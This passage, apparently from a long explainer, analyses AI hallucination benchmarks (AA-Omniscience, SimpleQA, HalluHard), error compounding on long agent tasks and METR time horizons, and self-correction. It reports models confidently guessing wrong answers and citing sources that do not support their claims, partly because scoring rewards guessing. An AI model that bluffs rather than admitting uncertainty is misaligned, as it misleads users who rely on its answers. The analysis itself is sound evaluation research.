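$$h = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often it is wrong overall. If *h* is this rate and *a* is the accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is *h*(1 − *a*).

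OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so it got about 37% of all questions wrong. It gave a partial answer or none to the other 6%. Anyone who takes 86% as the share of all questions answered wrong will think the model is wrong more than twice as often as it is. The website Live in the Future gives a figure of 1.51 confident wrong answers for every correct one, which is 86 divided by 57, but the true ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65.

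The same conversion works for other models. The table uses reported results on the first version of the test, and its last column leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% or 54% | 19% or 20% | 23% or 24% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 15% | 7% | 13% |

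The two figures for Astra may come from different settings. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed its net score as 44 at one level of reasoning effort and 43 at a higher one, which match 63 minus 19 and 63 minus 20. The denominator explains only part of the gap with OpenAI's own figure of 2%. Even as a share of all questions, Astra's wrong answers come to 19%, so OpenAI must have used easier questions, different tools or different grading.

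A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. A model that answered 99 questions correctly and one incorrectly would have a rate of 100%, and a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the first version was 1%, by MiniCPM5-1B, a small model. It rarely gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, but the rate doesn't measure how often it answered correctly.

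Net scores on this version rose quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the note that launched the test that November, reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Ten months later, Astra scored 44. Developers could have trained their models on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis published at launch, but those make up a tenth of the test. Turning every one from wrong to right would add 20 points, about half of the rise. Models that answer from memory therefore became considerably more reliable.

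The launch results also showed that more accurate models did not always have lower hallucination rates. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had hallucination rates more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose rate was below 30%.

### What a low rate costs

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 public questions and others that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones. Because of these changes, most models have lower net scores on the new version, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing them directly with scores on the old one.

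As of November 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, but this is not evidence that Google improved the model. New questions, corrected questions or different test settings are more likely causes. Removing questions that Argon already answered correctly could not have lowered the rate, because the denominator excludes them.

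Argon's low rate comes with fewer correct answers. On the first version, it answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. On version 1.1, Fable leads with 68%. Argon's accuracy is not among the top three that Artificial Analysis highlights, but the other figures set a limit on it. The net score is *a* − *h*(1 − *a*), which rearranges to

$$a = \frac{\text{net} + h}{1 + h}$$

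Argon is also outside the top three for net score, where the third-place model scored 46. Given that limit and its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy can be at most about 49%.

Fable's net score is 46 and its accuracy is 68%, so it must be wrong on about 22% of all questions, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of about 69%. Argon is wrong on between 2% and 4%. For every 100 questions, Argon gives at least 19 fewer correct answers than Fable and about 18 to 20 fewer wrong ones. Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and by the same formula it is right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. Carbon is a better choice than Fable if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

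Abstaining more often is useful only if a model abstains mainly on questions it would get wrong. Abstaining at random would remove correct and wrong answers in equal proportion, so the remaining answers would be no more reliable. Kalai and colleagues report results that help rule this out for GPT-5-mini. They ran the model on SimpleQA, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to make its best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

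| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about scoring | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A single sentence in the prompt nearly quadrupled the number of wrong answers. The extra answers covered about 62% of all the questions, and only roughly 9% of them were correct, compared with about 43% of the answers GPT-5-mini had chosen to give. This difference is hard to reconcile with Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer cannot detect when it should abstain. The detection was still far from reliable, because more than half of the answers the model chose to give were wrong.

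### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues claim that most benchmarks reward guessing. They base this on a survey of four popular leaderboards, which use ten different evaluations between them. Nine of the ten evaluations gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software, and it gives a patch that doesn't work the same score as an admission of uncertainty. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields, also ranks models by plain accuracy.

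The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but even WildBench may give too little credit for "I don't know". Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, a description that could fit "I don't know". A fair reply with some issues gets 5 or 6 points, and the listed issues include factual errors and hallucinations. A model could therefore score higher by inventing an answer than by admitting that it doesn't know.

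Humanity's Last Exam separately reports how well models' stated confidence is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that this cannot replace a measure of hallucination. A model that always answered wrongly and stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error, but it would mislead users who ignored its stated confidence. A model that always answered correctly with 0% confidence would have the largest possible calibration error.

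At least one prominent ranking has since changed its incentives. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index, and AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of it, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. If a model guesses instead of abstaining, a correct guess raises its accuracy, while a wrong one raises its hallucination rate. For a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, a guess improves the expected index score only if it is more than about 60% likely to be right. Under plain accuracy, any chance above zero would be enough. But AA-Omniscience is a small part of the index, and a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam still contributes another 10% based on correctness alone.

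### An experiment with stated penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics, their term for questions that include the penalty for errors, would make a simple way of reducing hallucinations more attractive to developers. They used SimpleQA and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

They used the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The idea is that a model will tend to repeat a fact it has learned, but will often give a different answer the second time if it is guessing.

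The rubrics in the main experiment gave partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention *t* and an error 0, the best choice is the same as under an error penalty of *L* when *t* equals the earlier confidence threshold, *L*/(1 + *L*). Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The table gives each model's scores out of 100, without and with the check.

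| Model | Plain accuracy, no rubric stated | Stated penalty of 0 | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowers plain accuracy because some of the answers it withholds are correct. For GPT-5 with no stated rubric, it removed correct answers to about 7% of the questions and wrong answers to about 30%. Plain accuracy therefore falls by 7 points, with no credit for the errors removed. If each wrong answer carries a penalty of *L*, the score changes by 30*L* − 7, which is positive for any penalty above about 0.23. The threshold is about 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.4 for Grok 4 and 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who set the penalty for an error at even half the value of a correct answer would have reason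 to use the check with any of these models, but a developer who followed the accuracy rankings would reject it.

Abstaining has no benefit when the penalty is zero, so the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points at that penalty come from the second attempt and are not evidence that abstaining more can raise accuracy. The result shows that a system given the scoring rule can use the same pair of answers in whichever way earns the higher score.

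Penalizing errors and telling the model about the penalty also have separate effects. A penalty of 1 favors the check even when the model isn't told about the penalty. In that case, the check raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28. Models without the check scored higher when told about the penalty, because they then withheld some weak answers on their own. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 5 to 18, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22.

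Even so, all four models scored below zero without the check at penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of *L*, a score below zero means that the share of correct answers is smaller than *L* times the share of wrong ones, so fewer than *L*/(1 + *L*) of the answers given were correct. At a penalty of 9, the models were instructed to answer only if they were more than 90% likely to be right, but fewer than 90% of the answers they gave were right.

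The check can't catch an error that the model makes twice. It missed about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's share may be higher because it had already abstained on about a third of the questions without the check, leaving fewer errors that are easy to catch.

Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend to rank the models. They acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that does well under an open rubric might not show good judgment in ordinary use.

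### References that do not support the claim

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience ask for short answers. In ordinary use, models often write several paragraphs with many claims, and the reader relies on citations to check them. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of output with 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the model is prompted to cite a source for its factual claims as it writes.

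A separate program then checks the citations. It extracts individual claims, searches the web for each source and reads the full text where it can, including PDF files. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference does not match a real source or the source does not fully support the claim. The program ignores statements of uncertainty, so a model doesn't lose points for saying it needs to check something.

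For programming, the researchers counted responses rather than individual claims, and they classed a response as a hallucination if it contained even one invented package, function or installation command. HalluHard's overall rate is therefore an average of four percentages, three of claims and one of responses.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, the lowest of any configuration. Search lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. It made the largest difference on research papers and medical guidelines, where Claude's rate fell from about 85% to below 30%. But with search, Claude's rate on programming rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

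A citation can fail because the reference is wrong, or because a real reference does not support what the model attributes to it. Fan and colleagues report both failures for research questions. The share of claims with a real reference that does not support them is the total hallucination rate minus the share with a faulty reference.

| Research questions | Faulty reference | Genuine reference, unsupported claim |
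|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6% | 46% |

Search removed most of the faulty references for both models, but for GPT-5.2 it barely changed the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. These errors are arguably worse for readers, who can catch an invented paper with a quick search but have to read a real one to discover that a finding was invented. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from search results. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources while GPT more often cited research papers, which may explain why Claude did better. If so, part of the problem is that the models lacked a tool for opening PDFs, which developers could provide.

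More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell again to 25.7% at high effort. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more references, so they had more chances to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. Some questions were about things that don't exist, such as a mountain called Everbriar or a paper with a made-up title. Others were about real but obscure things, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by little-known artists in local galleries. For art and research, the researchers used the same question templates for both kinds. On those questions, models abstained more often when the item was invented and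 gave false answers more often when it was real but obscure.

The researchers suggest that the training data contain a little information about an obscure item, which gives the model some chance of guessing right, but none about an invented item. This is a hypothesis, because they did not examine the training data. It only partly fits the mathematical account, since the singleton bound attributes unavoidable errors to facts missing from the data, whereas these errors seem to cluster around things that the data mention but cover poorly. Whatever the explanation, a test of only invented names would underestimate how often a model gives false answers about real but little-known subjects.

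### Hard questions and imperfect graders

Benchmark designers select questions that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. This selection can change measured error rates more than any difference between models. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family, even without web search, on LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, GPT-5's rate was 71.8% without reasoning and 64.8% with it. The rate that a typical user would see depends on what they ask, so neither benchmark measures it.

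If a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, its error rate is 10%. If the benchmark's designers then drop 500 questions that it answers correctly, its error rate rises to 20%, although the model hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis did something similar when it removed the easy questions from AA-Omniscience.

Tools can also make a test too easy. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of the test's reference answers are wrong, so there was little room left for improvement. SimpleQA is still useful for measuring what a model does when it has to rely on memory, but not for estimating how often a product with a search tool gets short factual questions wrong.

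Comparisons on the same questions are more reliable than the absolute rates. They can show that search removes faulty references, that telling a model to guess multiplies its errors, or that one model abstains more than another. The choice of questions within a test may matter less. When Artificial Analysis compared the public and private questions in version 1.1 across 86 models, the two sets of net scores differed by 0.2 points on average and were almost perfectly correlated.

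Graders are another source of error, especially for long answers. Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to check more than 120 claims from ten responses. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and the automatic judge agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a person agreed with the judge about support 86% of the time. If every disagreement went the same way, a measured rate of 30% could be off by 12 to 14 percentage points. In practice the errors went both ways, so the bias is probably smaller.

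The judge also rejected a genuine physics article because the model gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, so "faulty reference" covers small slips as well as invented papers. Some claims that HalluHard counts as hallucinations are true but badly cited. The benchmark's rates therefore measure unfaithfulness to sources, not the share of a model's statements that are false.

Most benchmarks also treat all errors alike. Kalai and colleagues note that making up an acronym's meaning does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point for either error, which is right only for users who want an answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be correct.

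Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, as in SimpleQA, a model that knew every fact would still be marked wrong on 3% of the questions. Argon answers between 2% and 4% of all questions incorrectly on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis has corrected faulty questions, so its answer key may be better than SimpleQA's, but when error rates are this low, a test needs an almost flawless key to distinguish a model that is occasionally wrong from one that is never wrong.

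## Experiments on errors in long tasks

The best-known argument that errors accumulate comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, he supposed that each token a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

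The same formula applies to the steps of a task. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed in about 90% of attempts. LeCun concluded that models that write one token after another are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land reported that he repeated this conclusion at New York University in September 2025.

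### What the formula assumes

The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but it assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that the system never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

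If errors cluster, the formula can greatly underestimate the share of tasks completed without error. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, but its errors come in bursts of ten. A burst then starts about once in a thousand steps, so about 90% of 100-step tasks contain no errors, compared with the 37% that the formula predicts.

Recovery makes an even larger difference. In a post that reports no results, Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a system that moves between two states, on track and off track. If the system goes off track with probability *e* at each step and gets back with probability *r*, its chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that is about 91%, however long the task. This model suits work that people judge by its final state, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests, but not tasks in which one wrong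 step, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone.

Even with all three assumptions in place, the formula sets no maximum length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*, where *p* is the accuracy per step:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With *s* at one half, a model that is 99% accurate per step can complete tasks of 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete tasks of 693. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore allows tasks ten times as long. So the argument depends on how low the error rate can go and whether it stays that low as a task continues.

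### A task with nothing to plan

A model can fail a long task because it lacks a fact, chooses a bad plan or carries out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues isolated the third cause by supplying both the facts and the plan. Their prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

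The experiment measured task accuracy, which is the share of attempts with no mistake so far, and turn accuracy, which is the share in which the latest addition is right, even if the total was already wrong. If a model has a total of 50 when the true total is 40, and the next word is worth 7, an answer of 57 counts as a correct turn.

The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its attempts. If its accuracy had been a constant 99% per turn, its task accuracy would have stayed above one half for 68 turns.

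Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on, although every turn required just one lookup and one addition. This contradicts the formula's assumption of a constant error rate and makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect at the start, so a test of single steps would not have revealed most of the difference.

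### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy might decline because the text gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history. A correct addition to a wrong total counted as correct, so the planted errors did not automatically make later answers wrong. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors once its own earlier errors are in the text it reads. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a list of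 wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer, but self-conditioning remained. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose.

Errors are therefore not independent, at least in these models. This gives LeCun's argument only limited support. Self-conditioning makes further mistakes more likely only after a first mistake, so it cannot lower the chance of a flawless run. It does make success less likely on tasks that allow recovery, where the formula would otherwise be too pessimistic.

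The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents, systems that use a model to take a series of actions, on three benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home). In one WebShop run, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers classified these cases by hand and had no comparable runs without the early mistake, so the agents might have failed anyway.

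### What reasoning models changed

Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error test on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter what share of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

The researchers offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation. Or earlier turns may influence the model less because the software removes their reasoning before the next turn. The researchers noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. In line with this, models without reasoning also did better when the software kept only the most recent turns. That remedy works for a running total, where a model needs only the latest figure, but it would fail on a task that depends on something from much earlier.

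Prompting models to verify the previous total at each turn, and recalculate it if necessary, was less effective. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context window and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models they tried could not handle more than six words.

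| Model with reasoning | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Error rate per step that the formula implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column, calculated from the list lengths, gives the error rate at which LeCun's formula would produce an 80% success rate. GPT-5 may have made more errors than this and corrected some of them. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that writing one token at a time prevents a model from completing long tasks correctly, because GPT-5 writes that way.

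The task is artificial, though, and a network could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel instead of step by step. As a check, the researchers had models multiply a chain of small matrices, a task believed to require sequential steps. Models without reasoning could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped substantially.

### Wrong references that return

HalluHard, the benchmark of cited answers, is closer to how people use chatbots. Fan and colleagues counted how many wrong references from a model's first answer to a research question reappeared in its next two answers. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

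Reasoning had no consistent effect. With reasoning, the share was lower for GPT-5.2, at 12.5%, but higher for GPT-5, at 9.4% compared with 5.4% without it. The complete immunity to earlier mistakes seen in the running-total task evidently does not extend to every kind of conversation.

Hallucination rates also rose with each turn on legal, research and medical questions. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models conditioning on their own mistakes. But they did not plant or remove any references to test this, and a model that misremembers a paper might cite it wrongly again even if it couldn't see its first attempt. Later questions may also be harder because they ask for more detail. In programming, the rate fell over the three turns, which the researchers attribute to the questions becoming narrower. Question difficulty can therefore outweigh any effect of earlier errors.

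Most wrong references did not return, but this doesn't mean that the models corrected them. A follow-up question may simply have concerned something else.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' failure rate accelerates as a task continues and that performance can collapse within sixteen steps when an agent chooses its own steps. Its projections are harder to use because it gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step but projects a 42% success rate over eight steps, whereas 0.61 compounded over eight steps gives about 2%.

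### Horizons and half-lives

METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve to the success rates. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its predicted success rate is 50%. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted rate is 80%.

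Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the multiplication argument to these data. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon *T*<sub>50</sub> is its half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model also implies that, relative to the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is 0.322 times as long (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth as long.

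Ord found that this one-parameter model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.322, given the noise. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

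People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, since 12 hours is eight half-lives, but they succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for 6 hours.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the human curve combines people of different ability.

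Later models departed further from the prediction. On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. The model failed more short tasks and fewer long ones than its half-life implies.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible survival curve, S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)<sup>*k*</sup>), in which the failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during a task if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the next one. Sinha and colleagues found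 the opposite for the running total.

### Why easy and hard tasks can produce the same gap

The two findings need not conflict, because METR's curve combines many different tasks. Ord had already warned about this in a footnote to his first essay. Some tasks are harder than others per minute of human time, and averaging over tasks with different constant failure rates produces a curve whose failure rate appears to fall.

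Suppose that 40% of tasks are hard for a model, with a half-life of 30 minutes, that 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours, and that the failure rate is constant within each task. Across the whole suite, the success rate would still be 80% for tasks of about 28 minutes and 50% for tasks of about 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5. Most failures on short tasks come from the hard group. Beyond a few hours, the model fails nearly all the hard tasks, so nearly all its successes come from the easy group, where the success rate declines slowly.

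Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point. If a curve of the kind METR fits has an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, it could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from a mixture of tasks with rising failure rates. Measuring the curve more accurately would not help to distinguish between the two.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether failure rates change within tasks. If a task has a constant failure rate, two separate attempts at it both succeed as often as one attempt at a similar task twice as long. This holds for every task in the mixture, so the length at which two attempts both succeed half the time should be half the ordinary horizon, and for four attempts it should be a quarter. These horizons would be shorter if failure rates fell within tasks and longer if they rose. Zhao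 cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-attempt horizon was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, not four times.

Zhao's own analysis of METR's data also points towards rising failure rates, with reservations. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. On the original suite, the estimates implied a rising rate for all five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's revised suite, they implied a rising rate for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

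The method assumes that separate attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, but the data cannot confirm either assumption. The rate could also rise because longer tasks are harder per minute of human time from the first minute. To settle the matter, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths and plant errors in it, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals. Zhao cites only three studies, including theirs, that vary the length of a task or score it step by step.

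### What longer horizons establish

METR (2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

Under the half-life model, GPT-4 had about an 18% chance of failing in each minute of human working time, and Mythos Preview had at most about 0.07%. These rates are averages over tasks of very different difficulty, but correcting for that could not plausibly eliminate a drop of more than 250-fold. The drop occurred without the major redesign that LeCun considered necessary, unless training models to reason counts as one. His formula may still describe how a given model's success declines with length,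 but *e* is not a fixed property of writing token by token, so the formula doesn't show that models can't do long tasks correctly.

Part of the improvement seems to come from recovering better from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's horizons, compared failed runs of an older GPT-4 model with those of a later model. The older model tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked, while the later one was markedly better at adapting to mistakes. The comparison was based on reading 63 transcripts rather than on a controlled experiment, but it counts against the assumption that agents never recover.

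Longer 50% horizons are much weaker evidence of high reliability. With a constant failure rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty, so he calls such figures "deeply uncertain". An organization that needs 99 successes in 100 therefore can't infer from a 50% horizon how long a task it can safely delegate.

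The tasks also favor AI agents. They all involve software or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that the data for many other kinds of work are less robust. A program can score every task, and an agent writing software can often run its code and read the error message. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, agents still struggled without such clear feedback. A model can therefore reach a horizon of many hours by responding to failures that its tools report, even if it cannot tell from its own text alone that something is wrong.

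## Experiments on self-correction

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer with no new information. This is harder than correction with external feedback, which gives the model information it lacked when it wrote the answer, such as an error message from running its code, a test result, a retrieved document or a person's correction.

Both kinds of correction can draw on three abilities: noticing that an answer is wrong, locating the mistake and repairing it. A model can have one without the others. In Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, models noticed many errors but did not locate or repair any. A model may also repair a mistake without locating it if it discards its solution and starts again.

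### When revising an answer helps

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly at first. It then reviews every answer, repairs a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. Its accuracy after the review is

$$a' = a + f(1-a) - ba$$

Revision improves accuracy only if *f*(1 − *a*) is greater than *ba*, where *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *f* is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, and *b* is the fraction of right answers it spoils. For example, a model with an initial accuracy of 80% might correct 20% of its wrong answers and spoil 5% of its right ones. Out of 100 questions, it would correct 4 of the 20 wrong answers and spoil 4 of the 80 right ones, so its accuracy would stay at 80%. If its initial accuracy were 95%, it would correct 1 of 5 wrong answers and spoil an average of 4.75 of 95 right ones, and its accuracy would fall to 91.25%.

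The model revises equally well in both cases, but in the second it has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. More accurate models therefore need to be more cautious about changing their answers. With a repair rate of 20%, a model that starts at 95% accuracy gains from revision only if it spoils fewer than about 1.1% of its right answers. At 99% accuracy, the limit is about 0.2%.

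How often a model repairs its wrong answers and how often it spoils its right ones both depend on how well it notices errors. For example, if a model notices half its errors and corrects 40% of those, it repairs 20% of its wrong answers. If it also wrongly suspects a tenth of its right answers and replaces half of those with wrong ones, it spoils 5% of its right answers.

Repeated revision doesn't necessarily lead to perfect accuracy either. If both rates stayed constant, accuracy would approach *f*/(*f* + *b*) from any starting point, which is 80% in this example. Miranda's model of a system that goes off track and recovers gives the same formula. In practice the repair rate probably falls from round to round, because the model repairs the easiest errors first.

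### Early claims and the missing answer key

In 2023, several groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticizing them. In Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, and can repeat the cycle. Other researchers reported that similar methods produced large gains on reasoning tests.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the reported gains from self-correction depended on an answer key. The software checked each answer against the key and stopped the revision once the answer was correct. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

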